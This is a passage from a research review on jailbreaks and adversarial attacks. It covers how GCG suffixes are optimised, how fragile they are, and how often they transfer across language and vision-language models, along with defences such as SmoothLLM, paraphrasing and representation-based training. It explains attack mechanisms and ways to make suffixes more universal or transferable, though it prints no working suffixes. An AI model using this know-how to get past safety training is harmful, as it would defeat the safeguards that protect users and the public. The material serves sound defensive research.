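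The original experiment by Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four Inception classifiers, all with ordinary training, with a perturbation limit of 16. One-step attacks transferred 54% of the time on average. Many-step attacks transferred 39% of the time when they pushed the image away from its correct label, and 12% when they pushed it towards the least likely label. The order was reversed on the source models, where the least-likely-label attacks caused errors on at least 99% of images and the one-step attacks on 62% to 70%.

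In a separate part of the study, a classifier trained on one-step attacks as a defence kept 73.9% accuracy against such attacks but only 1.5% against many-step attacks towards the least likely label. The methods that beat the defence were also the ones that transferred badly, but the transfer test used attacks made on undefended models. Kurakin and colleagues never tested whether attacks made on the defended classifier transferred to another one. They suggested overfitting to the parameters of a particular network, but said they hadn't looked into it further.

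Their results may even support a link between survival and transfer. One-step attacks transferred better, and they had also survived photographing better in the same researchers' experiment with printed pictures. The results do count against the assumption that a method which fools its source model more often will also transfer more often.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for attacks that an ordinary model misclassifies with high confidence, expecting these to transfer more easily. The attacks did transfer to a model protected by defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. But the search makes the smallest change to the image that reaches a given confidence, so a more confident attack usually changes the image more, and this may also help it transfer. Kurakin and colleagues compared methods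 under the same limit on the size of the change, and found that raising the limit improved transfer for all of them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a later study by Carlini and Wagner, comes closer to testing whether attacks overfit to a defence. They split a set of training pictures in half and trained a model on each half. Both models had a defence that adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier's labels. Attacks made on one defended model fooled the other 98% of the time, the same rate as when neither model had the defence, and the changes to the pictures were only 4% larger. Having to beat the defence did not change how often attacks transferred, at least between models that shared a defence, but the 98% rate without it left almost no room for an increase.

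Attacks made through the mean filter show the clearest sign of overfitting to a defence. They always beat the filter, but they lost nearly half their success on the undefended classifier and gained little against strong purifiers. Attacks made through DDIM lost only 12 percentage points on the undefended classifier and gained at least 50 against every purifier. Other defences block many of the perturbations that the mean filter lets through, so an attack can pass the filter without becoming robust in general.

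## Machine-optimised jailbreak suffixes: how fragile they are and how often they transfer

In text, the closest counterpart to an adversarial image is an optimised suffix, a string that a search program finds and an attacker adds to the end of an otherwise unchanged request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish, but it may get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have measured how easily these suffixes break and how often they work on other models, though mostly in separate studies.

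*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search method used in much of this research. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the source model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. It swaps tokens in the suffix over hundreds of steps, guided by the model's gradient.

### Text has no natural small distance

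Image researchers limit pixel changes because an attacked picture has to look normal to a person. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that nobody inspects chatbot prompts this way, so an attacker can add as much text as the model accepts. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, which would be a real constraint because GCG takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as an attack on an image model.

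The lack of a natural distance also makes survival harder to define, since even a small edit can change a prompt's tokens a good deal. Jain and colleagues changed the tokens without changing any characters, by splitting random words into smaller tokens, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". This cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 79% to 52% on Vicuna-7B and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco-7B, both open chatbots. Both models also answered some requests without a suffix, and slightly more of them after the change. With those answers subtracted, the suffixes lost 44% of their effect on Vicuna and 70% on Guanaco.

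Averaging gradients over altered copies of an image makes image attacks tolerate noise, but the method doesn't carry over directly to text. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that copies of a prompt with a few changed characters often split into different numbers of tokens. Their gradients then have different dimensions, so the search can't simply average them.

### The 2023 claim that suffixes transfer

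Zou and colleagues used GCG to make suffixes that each worked on many requests and on several small open models. Their method drew harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests from one of these models, a Vicuna. They then tried suffixes on commercial chatbots and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. They concluded that the suffixes were universal and highly transferable.

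The headline rates are the best that Zou and colleagues obtained. Robey and colleagues quote lower rates from the same study, between 32% and 35% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, for suffixes optimised on Vicuna. When they repeated this test about two months after the original paper appeared, they got 28.7% on GPT-3.5 and 24.9% on PaLM 2, but only 5.6% on GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably patched GPT-4 against such suffixes. The transfer rate to a commercial system can therefore fall sharply even if the attack itself hasn't changed.

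Similarity between models may also explain some of the transfer. Zou and colleagues note that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which could be why suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. Robey and colleagues found no transfer between Vicuna and Llama 2 in either direction.

### How many suffixes survive changed characters

Robey and colleagues made GCG suffixes for Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, then changed between 5% and 20% of the characters by inserting random characters, swapping scattered characters for random ones, or replacing one continuous patch. The unchanged suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. Nearly every kind and amount of change at least halved these rates. They report that some kinds of change brought success below 1% when applied to 10% of the characters, though the paper's text and a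 caption differ on which ones.

They built a smoothing defence, SmoothLLM, on this fragility. It uses N changed copies of the whole prompt and returns a response that agrees with the majority. If each copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defence blocks the attack with probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. A suffix that survives 20% of random changes (α = 0.8) gets past a vote of ten copies only about 0.6% of the time. To beat a large vote reliably, an attack has to survive well over half of the changes.

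The 1% figure probably doesn't show how often a single changed suffix works, because an appendix describes the measurements behind it as runs of the full defence, including the vote, with two to ten copies. Another of the paper's results allows an estimate of that rate. With two copies, the defence lets a harmful answer through only if both copies produce one. If a changed copy of a given prompt works with probability p, both work with probability p². The average of p over all prompts must then lie between the average of p² and the square root of that average.

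| Change to 10% of the characters | Vicuna: both copies work | Vicuna: one copy works (implied) | Llama 2: both copies work | Llama 2: one copy works (implied) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertions | 19.1% | 19–44% | 2.8% | 3–17% |
| Swaps | 13.9% | 14–37% | 3.1% | 3–18% |
| Patch | 39.8% | 40–63% | 11.0% | 11–33% |

Most suffixes are fragile under scattered changes, but on Vicuna a sizeable minority seem to survive. Estimates of how many survive could be too low because the defence also garbles the request, so some prompts may fail even though the suffix would have survived. They could also be too high because the judge counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Robey and colleagues found that a model could respond to heavily garbled prompts by saying that the question made no sense, and the judge counted such replies as jailbreaks.

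The prediction of how well the defence works is based on the assumption that a suffix keeps working until k of its characters have changed and then always fails. The average Vicuna prompt had 179 characters, 106 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of the prompt would alter about ten characters of the suffix. If every suffix failed after five changes, well under 1% of the altered copies would still work, but the implied rate for swaps is at least 14%. Unless the judge's errors explain the gap, some suffixes must be much more robust than others, even though the same search produced them.

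Readable jailbreaks survive these changes much more often. The paper compares GCG with PAIR, which uses a language model to write jailbreaks in ordinary language. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, the defence cut average success on four models from 24% to under 1% for GCG, and from 53% to 21% for PAIR. The defence also makes the model somewhat less useful. With 20 copies and the same share of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

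*SmoothLLM* originally described its defence as state of the art, but the abstract of the 2025 journal version says only that the defence "offers improved robustness".

### Paraphrasing often removes the suffix

Jain and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together, then had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the model saw it. Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffixes' effect. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco. Without a suffix, the rates were 5% and 31%.

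In most cases ChatGPT left the suffix out when it paraphrased the prompt, so this result doesn't show that the suffixes are sensitive to small changes in wording. Sometimes ChatGPT also refused to paraphrase a harmful request, so its safety training added to the target model's own. Paraphrasing harmless prompts lowered the quality of the models' answers by roughly 10% to 15%.

In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues combined the two defences by running the model on several rewrites of the prompt that keep its meaning, then aggregating the results. They write that earlier defences showed promise against token-based attacks such as GCG, but that none withstood attacks based on meaning without reducing the model's usefulness too much. In tests on three models and three kinds of jailbreak, their method balanced robustness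 and usefulness better than the other defences they compared.

A jailbreak that works through its meaning may well survive a faithful paraphrase, which preserves that meaning. It might also transfer more easily, because most chatbots interpret ordinary language in similar ways. The results for GCG suffixes may therefore not apply to readable jailbreaks.

### Transfer between open models often fails

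The paraphrase study also shows why measurements of transfer need a baseline. Alpaca-7B, which was not used to create the study's suffixes, answered 96% of harmful requests with them and 95% without them. Falcon-7B answered 70% with the suffixes and 78% without them. Despite the high raw rates, the suffixes added almost nothing on Alpaca and nothing on Falcon.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) subtracted this baseline in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They tested 13 open models on 25 requests, with a separate model as judge. Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had received preference-based safety training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The researchers made suffixes on three of Zou and colleagues' source groups, which contained one, two and four models, and ran the search three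 times for each group.

Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B, Koala-7B and MPT-7B, but for all six preference-trained models the average gain over requests without a suffix was close to zero. Two other search methods, one of which produces fluent text, gave similar results overall.

Optimising suffixes on the preference-trained models didn't help them transfer. Suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. But these suffixes were often weak even on the models they were optimised on. On the larger Llama 2, they raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. When the researchers ran the search on both sizes together, two of the three suffixes drew no harmful answers from either model. These tests therefore can't show whether a strong Llama 2 suffix would transfer.

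Many of the suffixes were universal, meaning they worked across many requests, but did not transfer to other models. On models that learned safe behaviour by imitating examples, suffixes made with 25 requests also worked on new requests from quite different areas, such as hate speech. Meade and colleagues found these models much easier to attack than preference-trained models, both directly and by transfer, although one small preference-trained model was an exception.

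They don't regard their results as contradicting those of 2023. With the original procedure and judge, they got success rates similar to those of Zou and colleagues on four open models and no success on Llama-2-7B. But the suffixes had been optimised on three of those four models, so only the fourth, MPT-7B, was a test of transfer. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4. They attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models, and stress that suffixes which transfer to preference-trained models may exist even if GCG doesn't find them reliably. The open models in these studies are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates may not hold for current models.

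### Overfitting explains only some of the failures

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that many-step image attacks may overfit to the source model. Jailbreak suffixes could overfit too, since the search evaluates hundreds of thousands of candidates on that model. Overfitting would make the suffixes both fragile and poor at transfer.

*Snare* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. Suffixes made on a base model often worked on that model but almost never on a version fine-tuned as a defence. Suffixes made on the fine-tuned version almost never worked on the base model, even though the two versions share an architecture and most of what they have learned. However, the developers designed the fine-tuning to hinder suffix searches, so an ordinary update might weaken an attack much less.

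Overfitting is a poor explanation for the Llama 2 results, because an overfitted suffix should at least work well on its source model. In the tests by Meade and colleagues, optimising the attack on several source models at once, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not produce transfer to the preference-trained models. The targets' resistance is a simpler explanation in both cases.

### Pushing a model away from refusal

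In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties inside models that are associated with transfer. On each of four open models, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. Most of what they call transfer is therefore between requests on one model, which is closer to universality than to transfer between models.

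Their measurements use a model's refusal direction. A language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, called activations. The refusal direction v is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and earlier research found that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. If a is the activation for a bare request and a′ the activation after a suffix is added, the three properties are:

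- Refusal connectivity, a · v, which measures how strongly the request points towards refusal before any attack.
- Suffix push, a · v − a′ · v, which measures how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift, the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to v, which measures how far the suffix moves the model in other directions.

Suffix push had the clearest link with success. On its own, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by between 13 and 35 on the other three models. With all three properties in one regression, more push still raised the odds on every model. Higher refusal connectivity lowered them on three of the four, while greater orthogonal shift raised them on two models and lowered them on the others. How similar the original and new requests were in meaning mattered little.

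The link between push and the outcome is hardly surprising, since a suffix that moves a model away from refusing will usually get an answer. Push may be best understood as an internal measure of the attack's strength on that model, and it doesn't explain why one suffix moves the model further than another.

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. This resembles the finding that image attacks transfer more easily from robust models to ordinary ones than the other way round. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, so the asymmetry may arise because Qwen is an easy target, not because of where the suffixes were made. When suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, push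 and refusal connectivity had effects like those within Qwen. In the other direction, too few attacks succeeded to find any significant effect.

They also tested whether changing these properties changes success. In one experiment, they reworded the requests and found that versions that pointed more strongly towards refusal were only slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

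In the other experiments, the search on Llama 3.2 was changed to favour suffixes with a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. At the best setting, favouring push raised the success rate across 20 requests from 1.4% to 2.1%. Favouring orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts. Stronger settings did worse than the unmodified search. The gains are large in relative terms but start from very low rates, and each is the best of six settings. All the attempts were on Llama 3.2, so these experiments don't show that a larger push makes suffixes work on other models.

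### What sets the more universal suffixes apart

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied universality on a larger scale. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes on the small model Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. Since a suffix made for one request often works on others, the search doesn't usually overfit the request, though it may still overfit the model.

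The researchers traced how the suffixes work. Before a chatbot replies, the software adds a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, lets the suffix influence these formatting tokens. When the researchers blocked this path in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all the attacks failed. When they copied the attention outputs at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

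To measure the suffix's influence, they calculated its share of the attention output at the last token before the reply. If Y is the whole output and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, the score is

(Yₛ · Y) / |Y|².

The scores of all the tokens in the prompt sum to 1. In what the researchers call hijacking, GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the request itself lost most of its influence.

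In a sample of 350 suffixes, the more universal ones hijacked more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the model layer where the link was strongest. The pattern also held when hijacking was measured only on prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

When the search favoured suffixes that hijack strongly, average universality rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5, where ordinary suffixes already did well. Reducing hijacking by weakening the strongest attention links while the model was running cut attack success from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and lowered scores on ordinary tasks by at most about two percentage points.

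This is better evidence of a cause than the correlations alone, but it concerns universality on the model that produced the suffix. If the end of the user's message dominates in the same way in other chatbots, suffixes that hijack strongly might also transfer well. They might also survive a few changed characters better, because they could lose some influence and still work. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested neither possibility.

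### No study has tested the same suffixes for both properties

No published study appears to have checked whether the individual suffixes that survive changes are also the ones that transfer. The closest evidence is in the appendices of *SmoothLLM*, which give transfer rates for suffixes from the two models used in the fragility tests. The table shows those rates alongside the two-copy results for swapped characters.

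| Suffixes made on | Success on source | Both changed copies work | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 13.9% | 28.7% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 3.1% | 16.6% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 27.9% |

The Vicuna suffixes survived perturbation more often than the Llama 2 suffixes, even relative to their higher starting rate, and transferred more often to four of the five targets. But they worked on their source model nearly twice as often. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate on the source gives an upper limit on the fooling rate, the share of working attacks that transfer. The limits for Vicuna's and Llama 2's suffixes are 29% and 32% on GPT-3.5, and 5.7% and 5.2% on GPT-4. Higher success on the source could therefore account for most of Vicuna's advantage in transfer, and Vicuna's training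 on ChatGPT's outputs could account for more. Two groups of suffixes are too few to establish a link between robustness and transfer.

The same figures suggest that suffixes can be fragile and still transfer. Most of the Vicuna suffixes stopped working after a 10% swap, yet more than a quarter of them worked on GPT-3.5. The true share that transferred may be lower, because the transfer rates have no baseline for bare requests and the judge only checked for refusal phrases. At its best settings, the smoothing defence cut success on the commercial models to below 1%, so the suffixes that had transferred were fragile there too.

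Researchers also haven't settled whether attacks that get past such defences transfer better or worse. Jain and colleagues listed the transfer of such attacks as an open question in 2023, and Meade and colleagues left the effect of defences out of their study.

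## Comparisons across many language models

The suffix studies each covered a limited set of models, while Angell and colleagues compared 20 language models on more than 10,000 jailbreak prompts. They found that transfer depends on how strong a jailbreak is on the source model and how similar the source and target models are. They did not perturb the prompts, so their results are relevant to perturbation only if strong jailbreaks also tend to survive it.

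### Two million responses

The 20 open-weight models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. The strategies include role-play, persuasion, ciphers and suffixes that earlier researchers had optimised. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of about two million responses. Another language model scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

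Angell and colleagues measure a prompt on the source model by its strength, the mean of its ten scores, and on the target model by its success, the highest of its ten scores there. They count a prompt as working on the target if its success is at least 0.5. This standard is lenient, because a jailbreak with a 10% chance of getting a full answer on each try would meet it 65% of the time.

For most prompts, all ten responses got the same score. But for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a test with a single response could have given either result. Even ten responses leave a lot of uncertainty, because a jailbreak that works 74% of the time will succeed on all ten in about one test in 20. In a recorded talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that ten responses were "nowhere near enough" to catch rare harmful answers.

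Every model received the same fixed prompts, so the "source" is the model whose scores are used to predict another model's. The main comparison therefore measures whether the same jailbreaks work on both models. The study separately tested, on a smaller scale, how well an attack made on one model works on another.

### Measuring how alike two models are

To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's internal representation of each prompt at a layer about 80% of the way through the network. For every prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is

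(neighbour links that both models have) / (neighbour links that at least one model has).

A score of 1 means each prompt has the same nearest neighbours in both models. If the models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. Scores above 0.5 were rare. The measure works for models of different sizes, and rotating or rescaling one model's representations as a whole doesn't change the score.

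Using harmless prompts keeps the models' refusal training from affecting the score directly, but this is also a weakness. A listener at the talk pointed out that a model would have nearly the same representations before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different requests. Angell agreed that one could construct such counterexamples, but argued that a link is more impressive if it appears even on harmless prompts. The researchers also chose the 80% layer because it predicted transfer best, which may make the link look somewhat stronger than it is.

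Similarity plays much the same role here as model discrepancy does in Zheng and colleagues' bound, although that bound compares how often attacks fail rather than how models represent prompts.

### Strength is a better guide between similar models

The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that fails on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that strength on the source perfectly separates the prompts that work on the target from those that fail. The researchers averaged the two directions of each pair, which leaves 190 comparisons.

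The AUROC tended to rise with the similarity between two models, and no highly similar pair had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for the same jailbreaks to work on both models. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large, and three of those are closely related 70-billion-parameter Llamas.

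AUROC measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it transfers, so it can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are strong on the source, and only the ten strongest work on the target. The AUROC is a perfect 1, even though 99% of the strong prompts fail to transfer.

The ranking may also partly reflect how mild the requests are. If a request is mild enough for most models to answer, its prompts will score well on both the source and the target, whichever jailbreak they use. Comparing different jailbreaks of the same request would remove this effect.

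In the talk, Angell called the correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family tend to be more similar, and they may also share training data or safety training. Either could make the same jailbreaks work on them.

### Making models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues used distillation, training three source models further to make each more like a target from another family. They used none of the target's responses to harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the largest pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two. Transfer rose for all three pairs, measured as the average success on the target of prompts that were strong on the source.

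For the 10,329 benchmark prompts, this result reflects a change in which prompts counted as strong on the source. The prompts and the target stayed the same, so no prompt worked any better on the target than before. In an example from the talk, one role-play jailbreak had an average strength of almost 0.9 on a Qwen model, but the target, a Llama model, mostly resisted it. After distillation, the Qwen model mostly resisted it too. When such prompts no longer count as strong on the source, they drop out of the average and it rises. The distilled model therefore became a better guide to the target's weaknesses.

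In a better test, the researchers also made new suffixes on the source models before and after distillation. The suffixes made after distillation transferred better at every level of source strength. According to Angell, the gain was marginal for the smallest pair and larger for the bigger pairs. This is good evidence that training a source to resemble its target can produce more transferable attacks.

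The distillation experiment is weaker evidence that the measured similarity causes transfer. Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, and transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer. Distillation also changes a model in other ways, and a model with extra training might produce different suffixes whichever model it imitated. A control that distils an unrelated model into the same source would help separate these explanations. The study covers only three pairs, with one training setup.

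### Strong jailbreaks are not always robust to perturbation

In this study, a jailbreak's strength is how reliably it works when the model answers the same prompt again. Only the random choice of words in the response differs between attempts. Perturbation changes the prompt, so the model may represent the request differently before it starts to respond.

The two kinds of reliability should be related if a change weakens every jailbreak by about the same amount. Suppose a model answers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its inclination to answer. Take two hypothetical jailbreaks, a suffix with z = 4.6 that works 99% of the time and a role-play prompt with z = 0.4 that works 60% of the time. If changing a few characters lowers z by 1 for both, the suffix still works 97% of the time and the role-play prompt 35%, so the stronger jailbreak is also more robust.

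However, the change needn't lower z equally for every jailbreak. If it lowers z by 8 for the suffix and by 1 for the role-play prompt, the suffix works only 3% of the time and the role-play prompt still works 35% of the time. In a real example, Robey and colleagues' Vicuna suffixes nearly always worked unchanged but were more fragile than readable jailbreaks.

Strength is therefore a reasonable stand-in for survival among jailbreaks of the same type, such as versions of one role-play prompt, but a poor one across types. It also can't distinguish between the strongest jailbreaks. A prompt with z = 5 and one with z = 10 both nearly always score ten out of ten, but z can fall much further for the second before it fails.

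The study supports part of the common-cause explanation, in which strong attacks both survive perturbation and transfer more often. It links strength to transfer, much as Ball and colleagues linked a suffix's success to how far it pushes a model away from refusal. Testing whether strength is also linked to survival would require perturbed versions of the same prompts.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the conference version of the study, adds that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than those that use ciphers. Its explanation is that ordinary language uses representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. This would fit a link between robustness to perturbation and transfer, because one can reword a persona prompt without losing its meaning, whereas a few wrong characters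 can ruin a coded message. But ciphers may transfer badly because some models can't decode them, which has little to do with robustness. In the talk, Angell gave an example in which a model misread a disguised request and answered harmlessly.

### Similarity within and between families

A later study, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), found that the link between similarity and transfer can reverse. It measured how often optimised suffixes transferred among about a dozen models from three families. It also compared the models' representations of harmful prompts, mainly using CKA, which is high when prompts with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. More similar pairs of models had more transfer within families (rank correlation 0.91) but less between families (−0.34). Three other similarity measures gave the same reversal.

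Wertheizer and colleagues used the raw attack success rate, which also depends on how easy the target is to jailbreak. If the easiest targets were unlike most of the sources, the correlation between families could turn negative even if similarity helped transfer. The AUROC is less sensitive to this because it compares prompts on the same target. Still, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about the pattern Angell and colleagues found. Their data mix pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, and the difference between the two groups could produce much of the overall trend.

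Wertheizer and colleagues also used the idea as a defence, training five models so that their representations of harmful prompts became less like those of another model. They then tried 2,000 suffix attacks made on 20 source models. At most 1.1% of the transferred attacks worked on any defended model. Before the training, 36% had worked on Mistral, the most vulnerable of the five.

Besides reducing similarity, the training pushed the models' representations of harmful prompts towards refusal, and for models that were poor at refusing, it could also include practice on written refusals. It was therefore not simply the reverse of the distillation experiment. Reducing similarity alone brought attack success close to zero, but at that strength it also garbled the models' answers to harmless requests, and garbled output in itself makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed.

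The defence lowered the success of attacks made directly on the defended models in 21 of 25 tests. If it worked only by making a model unlike the sources, it should do little against these attacks, because they use the defended model itself as the source. Wertheizer and colleagues take the result as a sign that the defence disrupts an internal direction that many jailbreaks use. It could equally mean that the models just became better at refusing. The defence did little against one method that rewrites requests in ordinary language, whose success rate on Llama 3 fell only from 50% to 42%.

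### Image jailbreaks that worked on only one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, that a strong jailbreak doesn't necessarily transfer. They tested more than 40 vision-language models with images optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Each image worked across many different requests on the model it was made for, but had almost no effect on other models. Transfer was no better when the source and target shared the same language model or the same image encoder. An image optimised for eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

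The researchers then tried easier cases, using models that had started with identical parts and differed only in the data used to train them to handle images. A judge rated the harmfulness of the source model's responses at about 87.5%. The image raised the rating from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on three target models trained with extra data, but had no effect on a target model with an additional stage of training.

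An attack image made after one pass through the training data also became less effective against each later version of the same model. After three passes, the harmfulness rating was about 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack. The later versions are altered copies of the source model, and theory gives the best reason to expect a perturbation-robust attack to transfer between such copies. These attacks were fragile to changes in the model, but the experiment did not alter the images, so it did not test whether the attacks would have survived noise or compression.

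Images did transfer better when the models were very similar. A single image made for eight close relatives of a target model usually worked nearly as well as possible on the target, though it still failed on the model with the additional training stage. Schaeffer and colleagues had no mathematical definition of "highly similar", and they stress that better image attacks might still transfer.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

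*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which Schaeffer co-wrote, proposes an explanation for these failures. Attacks on a model's input can transfer because models trained on similar data respond to inputs in similar ways, but attacks that alter a model's internal representations transfer only if the target model arranges its representations in the same way.

A small mathematical model illustrates the difference. One network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs w · φ(x) with fixed weights w. A second network rotates the representation and adjusts its weights so that its output is the same for every input. Any change to x therefore changes both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector δ to each representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation that relates the two representations.

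With a random rotation, the most effective δ for the first network is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, or 1.2% for H = 4,096, a typical value for a language model. Input attacks transfer perfectly by construction, because the two networks compute the same function. Real language models don't compute the same function, so this two-network example can't be used to predict how often input attacks succeed on them, but it does show why representation attacks can fail even in ideal conditions.

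The experiments mostly fit the account. The researchers trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. Attacks on the pixels worked almost as well on other classifiers as on the source, while attacks on internal layers transferred much less. Allowing larger changes made the attacks stronger on the source but, as in other cases, didn't improve transfer.

For language models, the researchers attacked the vectors that a model normally computes from its input tokens. These attacks rarely worked on independently developed models, but they transferred well among 13 versions of one Llama model with different amounts and kinds of further training. Any two of these versions represented the same text with vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

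CKA was much less useful for telling the two groups apart. It was above 0.99 for the related versions, but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. This is probably because CKA, like the neighbour measure of Angell and colleagues, ignores rotation. Both measures would rate the two networks in the mathematical model above as identical, even though attacks on their representations don't transfer. A high score on either measure may therefore help predict whether text jailbreaks transfer, since every model receives them as text, but is of little use for predicting whether attacks on internal representations do.

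### Why images might behave like internal attacks

In the vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, a small trained component called a projector converts the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* argues that an image therefore acts on the language model like a change to its internal representation. No two models had similar representations of images just after the projector. When the researchers attacked the representation at that point, leaving the projector out of the search, the attacks did transfer.

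Text suffixes could also transfer between vision-language models. The researchers made each suffix on two of these models and tried it on 14 others without an image. Success on the targets ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix, and seemed higher when the source and target shared a language model. Input attacks can therefore transfer, but whether they do depends heavily on the target, as Meade and colleagues found for ordinary language models.

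The conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), identifies alignment between internal representations as the deciding factor in transfer. It also suggests that mismatched components could be a natural defence.

The account doesn't rule out transferable images in general. Liu and Wang's shift-tolerant images often made vision-language models name the wrong object, even though they also passed through different encoders and projectors. An attack that makes a model misread an image may transfer more easily than one that makes it comply with a harmful request, because the first only has to change what the model recognises, while the second has to override its training to refuse.

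A newer result suggests that image jailbreaks can transfer too. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single source model to make image jailbreaks that tolerate random transformations. They report that these worked across other vision-language models and did better than earlier optimised images. They tested six open models from several families and three commercial ones. They think earlier attacks relied on fragile pixel details that only the source model responded to, while theirs rely on visual structures that different models recognise. This could explain how an image can work despite mismatched projectors, since each projector has learned to pass on what a picture shows.

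Of these studies, this one comes closest to making jailbreaks more robust to perturbation and seeing them transfer better. But Cui and colleagues also changed the goal of the search, which they consider crucial, partly because requiring tolerance to transformations made the loss less smooth. We therefore can't tell from the overall improvement how much of the transfer comes from robustness to perturbation.

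## Jailbreaks that beat defended and deployed language models

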